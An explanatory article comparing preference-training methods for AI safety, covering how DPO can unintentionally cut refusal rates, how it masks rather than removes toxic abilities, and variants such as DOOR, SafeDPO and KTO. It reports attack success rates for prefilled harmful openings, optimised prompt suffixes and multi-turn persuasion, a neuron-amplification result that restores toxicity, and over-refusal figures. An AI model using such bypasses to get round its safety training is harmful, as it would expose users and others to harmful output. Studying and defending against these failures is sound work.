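Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, produced the effect in real models with a single training prompt. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to respond with one token indicating whether it agreed. After SFT, they used DPO to train the model to prefer one token to another, and repeated this with ten different prompts. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and forms of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never"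 gained.

Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the notable gains went to the same word in lowercase or with a leading space. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that become more likely are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They suspect that it is often benign in general training, since DPO has improved many models' ability to follow instructions.

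### How training on refusals reduced refusals

Safety data makes the catastrophic kind more likely, because two refusals of the same request are nearly as similar as "No" and "Never". Razin and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests. For each harmful prompt in SORRY-Bench, a public test set, they sampled two answers from the model and had a judge model label each as a refusal or not. They always preferred a refusal to a non-refusal, and used a separate reward model to choose between two answers of the same type. They trained on 85% of the prompts and tested on the rest.

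The data contained no examples of helpfulness to balance against safety, so the training was meant only to increase refusals. Instead, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts.

Over 70% of the prompts had produced two refusals. As DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal over the other, both became less likely, and some of their probability shifted to answers that complied. Breaking the ties at random led to similar results, so the reward model's preferences were not the cause. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on all the pairs.

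To find the harmful pairs in advance, the researchers needed a measure of similarity for whole answers. They add up the internal vectors that the model produces over the chosen answer, which gives a vector C, and do the same for the rejected answer, which gives R. Their score, called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity), is

CHES = C · R − C · C

and a higher score means more similar answers. The formula comes from an analysis of how the chosen answer's log-probability changes during training. That analysis treats the internal vectors as if training could move each of them freely, which is a simplification, so it needed testing. The researchers sorted UltraFeedback, a large set of general preference pairs, by CHES and trained on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher the score of the group, the further the probability of its chosen answers fell. Groups with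 low scores made their chosen answers more likely. Counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

The raw score tends to be higher when the rejected answer is the longer one, so they corrected it for length on the safety data. When they trained again on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, the refusal rate rose. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made the refusal rate fall, as it had with the full set. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answers to the loss also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. Training on human-labelled answers from many different models caused no displacement.

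This result is striking for data efficiency because at least 85% of the pairs made training less effective. The pairs with the lowest scores mostly combined one refusal with one non-refusal, which suggests that developers could choose pairs without computing any vectors, by collecting those in which one answer is safe and the other is not. The experiment used two small models, and it measured refusals rather than harm. But its set-up is common, and anyone who samples pairs from a model that is already fairly safe will get many in which both answers are refusals.

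### What DPO changes inside the model

Training may reduce harmful output by removing the model's ability to produce it, or by leaving that ability intact but unused. Researchers have tried to find out which happens in DPO by comparing a model's internals before and after training, using toxic language as the test case.

Each layer of a language model contains a block of several thousand neurons. Each neuron responds to certain patterns in the model's running internal vector and adds its own fixed vector to it, in proportion to the neuron's activation. To find neurons that promote toxicity, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the model's internal space that best separates toxic from harmless comments. They then look for neurons whose fixed vectors point the same way.

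In the first detailed study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used GPT-2 Medium, a model from 2019. They built 24,576 pairs from sentences in Wikipedia articles. The chosen continuation was the model's ordinary output, and they steered the model towards toxic text to produce the rejected one. Training stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts selected to provoke extreme language, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

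In this model, DPO bypassed the ability to write toxic text but left it in place. The weights hardly changed. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means the same direction. The neurons that promote swearing and insults were intact, but they activated less because many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the internal vector away from the patterns that trigger them. When Lee and colleagues made seven of these neurons ten times more sensitive, toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, with no loss of fluency.

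In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether weaker activation of toxic neurons explains the drop in toxicity after DPO. They ran the original model with selected neurons set to their average activations after DPO. If those neurons were responsible, this change alone should lower toxicity about as much as DPO does. They used the same training pairs and provocative prompts as Lee and colleagues, but a different toxicity scorer.

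| Average toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original, 256 most toxic neurons substituted | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Original, all toxicity-reducing neurons substituted | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

The 256 most toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral and only about 3% in Llama and Gemma, so the earlier explanation fits GPT-2 best and the newer models poorly. DPO slightly shifts the activations of neurons throughout the network. Between 52% and 58% of neurons shift in the direction that reduces toxicity and the rest shift the other way, so the net improvement is the small difference between two large opposing effects.

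Yang and colleagues sort the helpful neurons into four groups, according to whether their fixed vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. Neurons pointing towards toxicity became less active, and those pointing away became more active. Together, the four groups roughly reproduce or exceed DPO's effect (last row of the table). The groups contain, by definition, only neurons whose changes reduced toxicity, so this result is less informative than the number of neurons it takes, which is about 240,000 in Llama.

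They also used the finding to reduce toxicity without any training. Shifting the activations of about half the neurons by 1%, in a direction based on each neuron's fixed vector, lowered toxicity to 0.241 in Llama, the same as DPO, and to 0.125 in Mistral, well below DPO. This method needs a toxicity probe but no preference pairs. It reduced quality somewhat, as the overlap between Llama's continuations and real Wikipedia text fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

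They conclude that DPO only thinly masks harmful abilities and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network might expose them. Lee and colleagues demonstrated such a disturbance directly in GPT-2, but for the larger models the conclusion is inferred from how thinly the changes are spread. It is consistent with behavioral tests by Qi and colleagues, who got harmful answers from a safety-trained Llama by supplying a few words.

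Neither study shows that DPO's effect is shallower than SFT's, because neither examined the internals of a model trained with SFT on the same material. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO's penalty for leaving the reference model spreads out the changes, and that SFT, without the penalty, may make larger and more local ones. Toxicity of this kind is also a narrow form of harm. A single direction may capture swearing reasonably well but miss other harms, such as calm instructions for making a weapon. Even for toxicity, Yang and colleagues found that many neurons in GPT-2 reduced it along one of the three directions they tried and increased it along another.

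### Separating the refusal from the harmful answer

Researchers have proposed many variants of DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by whether they change the data, the training process, the constraint that keeps the model near its reference, or a property of the resulting model, such as its tendency to write long answers. Three recent variants address problems described above.

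Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that DPO can obtain a large margin just by making the harmful answer very unlikely. The weight σ(−margin) then falls to nearly zero, and training stops reinforcing the refusal, however improbable it still is. The researchers confirmed this on a model trained with DPO. After the opening of a harmful answer, it gave the words of a refusal a lower probability than the original model did.

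Their method, DOOR, replaces the paired loss with two separate terms. For the safe answer it uses the ordinary SFT loss, which keeps pushing until the refusal itself is likely. For the harmful answer y⁻ it uses

−(2/β) · ln σ(−β L(y⁻))

This term lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to the reference model. It weakens as that answer becomes rare, whereas an unweighted loss would keep pushing the probability down. The SFT term also uses examples like those Qi and colleagues designed, which already supply the first words of a harmful answer. Ordinary instructions make up the rest of the training data. Another version, W-DOOR, puts more weight on the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot".

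The harmful answers were easy to produce because the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model to be harmful and had it write them. They then checked the pairs by hand. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, and its first three rows are attack success rates. All the trained versions learned from records with harmful openings.

| | Original | SFT | DPO | DOOR | W-DOOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
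| Opening of a harmful answer supplied | 54.7% | 7.1% | 21.0% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| Optimised text added to the prompt | 30.7% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Gradual persuasion over several turns | 52.1% | 51.1% | 52.1% | 48.9% | 44.7% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 40.9% | 39.6% | 45.6% | 40.7% | 44.0% |

DOOR clearly beats DPO, but on the first attack SFT alone accounts for most of the gain. Switching from DPO to SFT lowers attack success by 13.9 percentage points, and adding the separate term for harmful answers lowers it by another 1.6. The term helps more against optimised text, where it lowers attack success from 14.3% to 9.3%. No version does much against persuasion over several turns, which the training data did not include. DPO also had the highest over-refusal rate, and in Gemma-2-2B it reduced accuracy on an everyday reasoning test from 53.6% to 47.8%, compared with 50.4% for DOOR.

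### Anchoring the chosen answer

SLIME makes a similar repair for general training. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, drop the reference model and build the loss from three parts:

- an SFT term on the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.1, which directly opposes likelihood displacement
- a penalty that grows when individual tokens of the rejected answer become very improbable
- a term that widens the gap between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token, and switches off completely once the gap reaches 1.5

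The second part exists because a rejected answer is usually fluent and partly correct, so lowering its probability without limit also makes good grammar and sound reasoning less likely. With the published settings, a rejected token that still has a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.01 to the loss, and one whose probability has fallen to 0.01 adds about 2.1.

Afanasyev and Iov compared the methods on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, using a third of UltraFeedback for SFT and the rest for preference training. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, SLIME beat DPO on all three: 5.49 against 4.92 for Llama3.2-3B, 5.93 against 5.30 for Qwen3-4B, and 6.15 against 5.15 for Gemma3-4B. On the harder Arena-Hard test the results were closer, and DPO scored higher on Llama (11.1 against 9.7). Removing SLIME's SFT term lowered Gemma's MT-Bench score the most, from 6.15 to 5.21, while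 removing the penalty on improbable tokens lowered it to 5.74.

These tests measure answer quality and include no harmful prompts. The SFT term should also help in safety training, because Razin and colleagues found that a similar addition stopped their refusal rates from falling. The penalty on improbable tokens is less likely to help. If the rejected answer is a burglary guide, a developer wants its tokens to become improbable, and the penalty works against that.

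### Using safety labels to correct the pairs

Likelihood displacement aside, DPO is only as safe as its preferences. Annotators who judge helpfulness will sometimes prefer the burglary guide to the refusal, and the loss then trains the model to write it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, deal with this by adding a safe-or-unsafe label to each answer and editing the pairs before training:

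| Preferred answer | Other answer | What SafeDPO does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or unsafe | Keeps the pair |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swaps the two |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discards the pair |

The justification for editing the pairs comes from the formula for the best model, p*. If every unsafe answer has a reward of minus infinity, exp(r/β) is zero for those answers and p* never gives them. A safe answer must then always be preferred to an unsafe one, however helpful the annotators found each. Kim and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, training on the edited pairs is equivalent to training on preferences that follow the new rewards. Ordinary DPO cannot learn that the answers in the discarded pairs are dangerous, because it uses only the difference in reward between the two answers.

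SafeDPO also subtracts a constant Δ from the margin whenever a pair has one safe and one unsafe answer. In runs A and B above, the margin was 1.0 and the weight had dropped to 0.27. With Δ = 5, the loss would use a margin of −4 and the weight would be 0.98, so training would keep widening the margin for much longer. Runs A and B would still have equal losses, so Δ does not rule out displacement.

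The experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a public set of about 27,000 training pairs that already includes the safety labels, and a 7-billion-parameter model that had gone through SFT on the same data. A model trained to score harm classified about 97% of SafeDPO's answers to the test prompts as harmless, and GPT-4 classified 100% as harmless. For models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the share of harmless answers stayed between 95.5% and 97.9%. Most of the improvement came from editing the pairs. The share was already high with Δ at zero, and adding Δ to ordinary DPO did not match it. Setting Δ to 50 made the answers less helpful.

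The comparison on XSTest shows the effect of the labels. It measures the harmless share on the benchmark's 200 unsafe prompts and over-refusal on its 250 safe prompts.

| Training | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness preferences | 14.5% | 0% |
| The same, without pairs whose preferred answer is unsafe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on judgements of which answer is safer | 81.5% | 4.0% |
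| SafeRLHF, a reinforcement learning method | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Asking annotators to judge safety raised the share of harmless answers by 67 percentage points without any change to the loss. Deleting the bad pairs achieved little because it also removed the pairs that could have taught the model to prefer a safe answer to an unsafe one. SafeDPO closed the remaining gap, but its model refused three times as many harmless prompts as the one trained with DPO on safety judgements.

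Five human annotators also rated answers to 100 of the test questions. They gave SafeDPO 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, almost the same as SafeRLHF (0.932 and 0.497), while the SFT model scored 0.43 and 0.868. The automatic judges had rated SafeDPO's helpfulness much more favourably, and Kim and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may count safety as part of helpfulness. SafeDPO is simpler to run than SafeRLHF, which trains extra networks to score the answers, but it needs more annotation than plain DPO because annotators have to judge the safety of both answers to every prompt as well as compare them.

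## Kahneman-Tversky Optimization: learning from single labelled answers

KTO compares one answer's log-ratio with a reference point estimated from the other examples in the batch, whereas DPO compares two answers to the same prompt. The form of KTO's comparison comes from a theory about how people judge gambles.

### From gambles to answers

Prospect theory explains why people turn down bets that would pay off on average. It holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. An employee who expected a bonus of $1,000 and receives $800 may feel that she has lost $200. A loss also hurts more than an equal gain pleases. In the 1992 version of the theory, an outcome z has the subjective value

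(z − z₀)^α if z is at or above the reference point z₀

−λ(z₀ − z)^α if z is below it

Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with money gave median values of 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ. With a reference point of zero, winning $100 has a value of 57.5 and losing $100 has a value of −129.5. A coin toss between the two has an average value of −36, so the typical person refuses it even though the expected gain is $0.

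KTO treats an answer's log-ratio as the outcome. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence from the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of answers generated by the model being trained. A desirable answer counts as a gain if its log-ratio is above that average. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with the logistic function σ because the exponent made training numerically unstable. Like the power function, σ is steepest at the reference point and flattens on both sides.

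KTO keeps less of Kahneman and Tversky's psychology than its name suggests. It splits λ into two weights, λ_D for desirable answers and λ_U for undesirable ones. These depend on the label, not on which side of z₀ the outcome falls, and both default to 1, which removes loss aversion. KTO's logistic function σ also flattens much faster than the original function. The slope of σ soon falls almost to zero, whereas the original function still has 58% of its slope when an outcome is 100 times further from the reference point.

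KTO also leaves out prospect theory's account of how people misjudge probabilities, such as their tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (*Humanline*, 2025) later added a version of this account to KTO, DPO and a reinforcement learning method. As they concede, nobody has shown that a theory developed to explain choices about money extends to text, so the case for KTO rests on how well it trains models.

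### The loss

With L(y) again standing for the log-ratio of answer y, the value of a labelled answer is

v = λ_D · σ(β[L(y) − z₀]) if the answer is desirable

v = λ_U · σ(β[z₀ − L(y)]) if it is undesirable

The loss for one answer is λ − v, where λ is the weight for that answer's label. With both weights at 1, the loss lies between 0 and 1. It falls as a refusal's log-ratio rises above z₀ or a burglary guide's log-ratio drops below it.

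Unlike DPO's loss, KTO's loss depends on each answer's own log-ratio, so it differs between runs A and B in the DPO example. If z₀ is zero in both runs, the KTO losses for the two answers add up to 0.76 in run A and 0.79 in run B. The loss is slightly higher in run B, as it should be, because the refusal became less likely there. Likelihood displacement can still happen with KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that the log-ratios of desirable and undesirable answers fall together when the learning rate is too high.

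Absolute labels also help when every answer to a prompt is dangerous. If moderators have labelled two burglary guides undesirable, KTO lowers the probability of both, whereas DPO would train the model to prefer the less harmful one. This advantage disappears when a developer creates the labels by splitting preference pairs into desirable and undesirable answers.

### Estimating the reference point

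Calculating z₀ properly would require sampling new answers from the model at every training step, which is slow. KTO instead estimates z₀ by shifting the answers in a batch by one place, so that the first prompt gets the second answer, the second prompt gets the third, and so on. It then averages the log-ratios of these mismatched answers and uses zero if the average is negative.

Suppose a batch contains the burglary prompt, a request for a cake recipe and a question about tax. If the three mismatched log-ratios are 9, −2 and 8, z₀ is their average, 5. If they are −4, −1 and 2, the average is −1, but z₀ is 0 because a true KL divergence cannot be negative.

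Mismatched answers are useful because correctly matched ones give a poor estimate of the average log-ratio. People often selected the matched answers for being especially good or bad, so their log-ratios tend to be extreme. If the model has become more likely to write a refusal after any prompt, including the one about cake, the mismatched log-ratios rise and so does z₀. The log-ratio for refusing the burglary prompt must then rise further before it counts as a gain. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this forces the model to learn what makes an answer desirable.

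The reference point z₀ gives only weak protection against over-refusal. Training computes no gradient through it, so it only changes how strongly each labelled answer moves the model. No part of the loss directly lowers the probability of refusing the cake request.

The KL estimate is also biased, and it is noisy in small batches. Hugging Face recommends processing at least four examples at a time. Accumulating gradients over smaller batches doesn't solve the problem, because each batch still has its own poor estimate. In a study of toxicity in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, the KL estimate spiked during KTO training, which led to a proposed variant called KTO-S.

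Some developers can do without the mismatched answers. If the model has already gone through SFT on the same desirable answers, the estimate soon approaches zero, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say it can then be fixed at zero. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) applied KTO to models that refine a whole text in parallel, for which the usual estimate takes too much computation. They instead used the average score of the batch's own answers, which keeps more examples on the steep part of the curve.

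### Which examples move the model

For one labelled answer, a training step moves the model's weights in the direction

± λ · β · σ(βz) · [1 − σ(βz)] · ∇ ln p(y | x), where z = L(y) − z₀

The sign is plus for a desirable answer and minus for an undesirable one. The product σ(βz)[1 − σ(βz)] is the slope of the logistic curve and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the log-ratio equals z₀. At the start of training, z₀ and every log-ratio are zero, so the product starts at its maximum for every answer.

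A later point in training might have β at 0.1, z₀ at 5 and both weights at 1. A desirable answer with a log-ratio of 10 is then 5 above the reference point, so βz is 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the slope is 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.235, and multiplying by β gives a gradient weight of 0.0235. The table also includes two undesirable answers.

| Label | Log-ratio | βz | Loss | Slope | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
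| Desirable | +10 | 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.235 | 0.0235 |
| Undesirable | −60 | −6.5 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.00015 |
| Undesirable | +60 | 5.5 | 0.996 | 0.0041 | 0.00041 |

The undesirable answer at −60 barely changes the model, which is reasonable because training has already made that answer extremely unlikely. The undesirable answer at +60 also barely changes the model, even though it has become far more likely and has almost the highest possible loss. Its gradient weight is 58 times smaller than that of the desirable answer. DPO, by contrast, gives a pair that the model ranks wrongly by a margin of 5.5 a weight of 0.996, close to the maximum of 1.

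Log-ratios of this size are plausible because they add up over tokens. A 300-token answer reaches +60 if each token has become 22% more likely on average. Long answers can therefore reach the flat parts of the curve with smaller changes per token than short answers need.

The flat ends of the loss curve limit the effect of wrong labels on KTO. If a moderator marks one burglary guide "desirable" by mistake, that example at first moves the model as much as any other. As the correctly labelled examples teach the model to avoid such guides, the guide's log-ratio falls and the wrong label loses its influence. In DPO, a pair whose answers were swapped by mistake would gain weight as the model learned to rank them correctly.

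The same property can stop KTO from learning hard cases. If the model has moved a long way in the wrong direction on a correctly labelled example, KTO ignores that example because the loss treats it the same as a labelling error. In safety training, such a case might be a long, fluent harmful answer that helpfulness training has made much more likely.

Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. In the example, lowering β to 0.01 raises the slope for the answer at +60 from 0.0041 to 0.232, so that answer moves the model 93% as much as the desirable answer does. But the desirable answer's gradient weight falls from 0.0235 to 0.0025, so more passes are needed. A lower β also allows the model to move further from its reference.

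### Unbalanced labels and sensitive settings

Real logs seldom contain equal numbers of good and bad answers. With n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

λ_D · n_D / (λ_U · n_U) lies between 1 and 1.5

The hypothetical company with 600 safe and 4,400 unsafe answers could leave λ_U at 1 and set λ_D between 7.3 and 11. Hugging Face's slightly narrower range, from 1:1 to 4:3, would put λ_D between 7.3 and 9.8.

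Both ranges give desirable answers at least as much total weight as undesirable ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues found their range by experiment, and suggest that it works because producing good answers matters more on most benchmarks than avoiding bad ones. When Jindal and colleagues varied the ratio, their model also benefited more from desirable examples. For preventing toxicity, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that giving undesirable answers more total weight may work better (λ_D · n_D < λ_U · n_U).

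They suggest this as a possibility but report no toxicity results for it, and their general tests show its possible drawbacks. They trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback answers with equal numbers of each label, keeping λ_U at 1.

| λ_D | GSM8K (school mathematics) | BBH (varied reasoning tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| 0.75 | 52.0% | 50.6% |
| 1 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
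| 1.33 | 52.0% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 43.0% | 45.3% |

Halving the weight on desirable answers lowered the BBH score by 22 points. A developer who gives undesirable answers more weight to reduce harm should therefore also check general ability.

The learning rate matters even more, according to Ethayarajh and colleagues. They find that KTO usually needs a rate 2 to 10 times higher than DPO's, and recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶. But Hugging Face advises staying at or below 1 × 10⁻⁶ for most models when β is 0.1. This disagreement helps explain why the Korean project needed several rounds of tuning.

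KTO can run with only one type of label. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that training on desirable answers alone gave results similar to SFT when β was small. Hugging Face reports that some users have succeeded with only undesirable answers, but recommends a conservative learning rate.

### The original experiments

In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on seven models from two older families, Pythia (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and Llama (7 to 30 billion). The training data combined three public preference sets, including Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO trained on *n* pairs of answers, and KTO trained on the same pairs split into 2*n* labelled answers. Both used DPO's default learning rate, which probably put KTO at a disadvantage.

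GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the answers that SFT would have used as targets, giving one verdict that covered helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. The win rates mostly measure general answer quality. A model could raise its win rate by being more concise without being safer, and the experiments did not measure how often the models gave harmful answers to harmful prompts.

After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every model size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference, which the researchers take as a sign that KTO has an advantage only when the model is capable enough.

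KTO without SFT did about as well as SFT followed by KTO on the 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models. No other method tested could skip SFT without doing worse. DPO without SFT produced much longer answers and sometimes invented whole conversations, which a judge told to value conciseness would mark down. KTO without SFT kept the average length roughly constant.

Because these labels came from pairs, KTO might have benefited from seeing a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. To test this, the researchers trained Llama-7B after randomly discarding increasing shares of the desirable answers and keeping all the undesirable ones. Discarding 90% of the desirable answers cut the total number of answers by 45% and left most of the remaining answers without a partner. With λ_D raised to 13.33, KTO trained on this reduced set still beat DPO trained on all the pairs.

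A stricter test used only one answer per prompt from OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, which cut the training data by 72%. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting Mistral-7B models' answers to the SFT targets, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Training of Mistral-7B | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 60.0% ± 3.7 |
| KTO, all answers | 65.2% ± 3.6 |
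| KTO, one answer per prompt | 63.1% ± 3.6 |

KTO used much less data than DPO in this test. The intervals overlap, so the result is better evidence that KTO matched DPO than that it beat DPO. Human raters saw a larger difference between the KTO and DPO models trained on all the data. In 214 comparisons for each model, they preferred KTO's answers to the targets 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1% of the time, a significant difference.

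On UltraFeedback, the Zephyr model scored 53.5% on GSM8K after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. KTO scored 50.0% when trained on only one answer from each pair, which halved the data. With the full data but no reference point, it scored 49.5%. These differences are large, but GSM8K tests mathematics, and a model can improve at mathematics without producing fewer harmful outputs.

### When DPO should win

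Ethayarajh and colleagues call KTO the natural choice for good-or-bad labels, especially unbalanced ones. For preference pairs, they expect DPO to do better when the data has little noise and few contradictions, because KTO may ignore hard examples that are correctly labelled. If there is enough noise or contradiction, ignoring hard examples becomes an advantage and KTO should do better. They believe most public preference datasets are noisy or contradictory enough for this to happen, and give this as one reason for KTO's good results.

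"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" bases its argument about contradictory preferences on a prompt with only two possible answers. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, while the reference model gives A with probability 0.3. DPO's best model multiplies the odds of A by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). If β is 1, the odds rise from 0.43 to 0.64 and the probability of A rises to 0.39, so the model still usually gives the answer that most annotators rejected. KTO with equal weights keeps moving the model towards A, although the steps shrink as its value curve flattens.

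This failure of DPO is much harder to produce at the usual setting of 0.1, where the odds of A are multiplied by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and its probability rises to 0.96. DPO would favour B only if the reference model gave A a probability at least 58 times lower than B's. A modest initial bias towards B is not enough, but a gap that large can occur with long answers, whose probabilities often differ by large factors.

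Following the majority is also not always safe. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO favours the majority when annotators disagree, and that annotators do not represent the whole population. If most annotators see nothing wrong with a slur that members of the targeted group recognise, a model trained with KTO will learn the majority's judgement.

### Later tests

Guo, Li and Chen (2025) tested several of these claims in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* while developing a rival method. After SFT, they trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's conversations and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judge its answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. They doubled KTO's batch size so that it took the same number of training steps as DPO. Across a range of β values, KTO had clearly higher win rates than DPO, and its answers were a more reasonable length.

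KTO was still not fully stable. With β at 0.1, the average length of its answers grew from 113.6 to 235.6 during training, and its win rate fell by 6.64%. Guo and colleagues suspect that the flat ends of the logistic curve are the cause. Training on early examples can lower the probability of a desirable answer that appears later in the data. By the time training reaches that answer, its log-ratio may be so low that the answer has almost no influence on the model.

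The original researchers reported a clear advantage for KTO on UltraFeedback, but later results were mixed. Guo and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model with each method at several β values and took the best result for each test.

| Test | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate corrected for length | 18.36% | 17.39% |
| MT-Bench, conversation (out of 10) | 5.52 | 5.98 |
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 19.22% | 25.69% |
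| ARC, science questions | 61.77% | 55.38% |
| TruthfulQA, avoiding common falsehoods | 43.45% | 41.00% |

Researchers also disagree about whether the curve should flatten on both sides. *LaneRoPE* (2026), which trains a model to coordinate several pieces of text as it writes them in parallel, replaced KTO's logistic curve with one that flattens on only one side. The usual curve would have blocked learning at the start because the modified model's probabilities did not yet match those of its reference. But when Ethayarajh and colleagues tried a one-sided curve on Zephyr, the GSM8K score fell by 11.0 points and the BBH score by 9.4. The best shape probably depends on how far the model is from its reference and how many labels are wrong.

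Evidence on noisy data partly supports the original theory. *SeaPO* (2025) compared ordinary preference data, in which the chosen and rejected answers may both be correct, with data that had errors deliberately added to the rejected answers. On the ordinary data, DPO's results were slightly volatile, while KTO brought a modest improvement. With the added errors, DPO's results rose by almost 4 points, as the theory would predict. But KTO did even better on the same data, so clearer pairs were not enough to put DPO ahead.

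KTO's tolerance of unbalanced labels has a limit. Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of either the desirable or the undesirable answers in Anthropic's data, whereas the original test discarded at most 90%. KTO still reached a win rate of 48.33% with only 1% of the undesirable answers left, but when only 1% of the desirable answers were left, the win rate fell to 22.56% and the model produced many repeated and meaningless tokens. Raising β tenfold and then a hundredfold did not fix this.

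An undesirable example lowers the probability of one answer but doesn't show what should replace it, which probably explains why the shortage of good answers did more damage. The hypothetical company's log has about seven unsafe answers for each safe one, which is within the range that worked for Llama-7B. Training on a log made up almost entirely of moderators' reports of harmful answers would be much riskier unless some good answers were added.

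Logs of real users' ratings also differ from split preference pairs because the good and bad answers may belong to different kinds of prompt. For example, users may give a thumbs-up mostly to cake recipes and a thumbs-down mostly to answers about medicine. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) trains the model as a classifier that separates good answers from bad ones, with a correction for differences between the two groups, and reports better results on real ratings with two base models. Ethayarajh and colleagues' one-answer-per-prompt test did not reproduce this difference, because it still drew its prompts from a preference set.

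## A three-way comparison on Singlish toxicity

The original KTO experiments measured general answer quality, so they couldn't show which method reduces harm the most. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) trained one model with SFT, DPO, KTO and combinations of the three, and measured toxicity, refusals and over-refusal. They conclude that SFT followed by KTO gives the safest model and uses samples more efficiently than DPO. Most of them worked at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and they presented the study at the AI conference AAAI 2026.

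The comparison focused on toxic text in Singlish, which mixes English with Malay, Tamil, Mandarin and Chinese dialects such as Hokkien. Safety tools built for standard English miss much of the abuse written in Singlish. In *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) give the example of a slur for Indian nationals that comes from the initials of a trade agreement. A model or filter that was not trained on this usage treats the slur as a reference to trade policy.

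The starting model was SEA-Lion-v2.1-Instruct, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B adapted for South-East Asian languages. GovTech Singapore has published the model trained with SFT and KTO, so outsiders can test it themselves.

### The data and settings

Lim and colleagues trained on 25,000 samples built from unsafe and safe prompts. Each safe prompt had one answer, while each unsafe prompt had two: a refusal written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and an answer from SEA-Lion itself. DPO and KTO used this data differently.

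| Answer | Role in DPO | Role in KTO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's refusal of an unsafe prompt | Chosen | Desirable |
| SEA-Lion's own answer to an unsafe prompt | Rejected | Undesirable |
| Single answer to a safe prompt | Not used | Desirable |

DPO therefore never saw a safe prompt during preference training, while KTO did.

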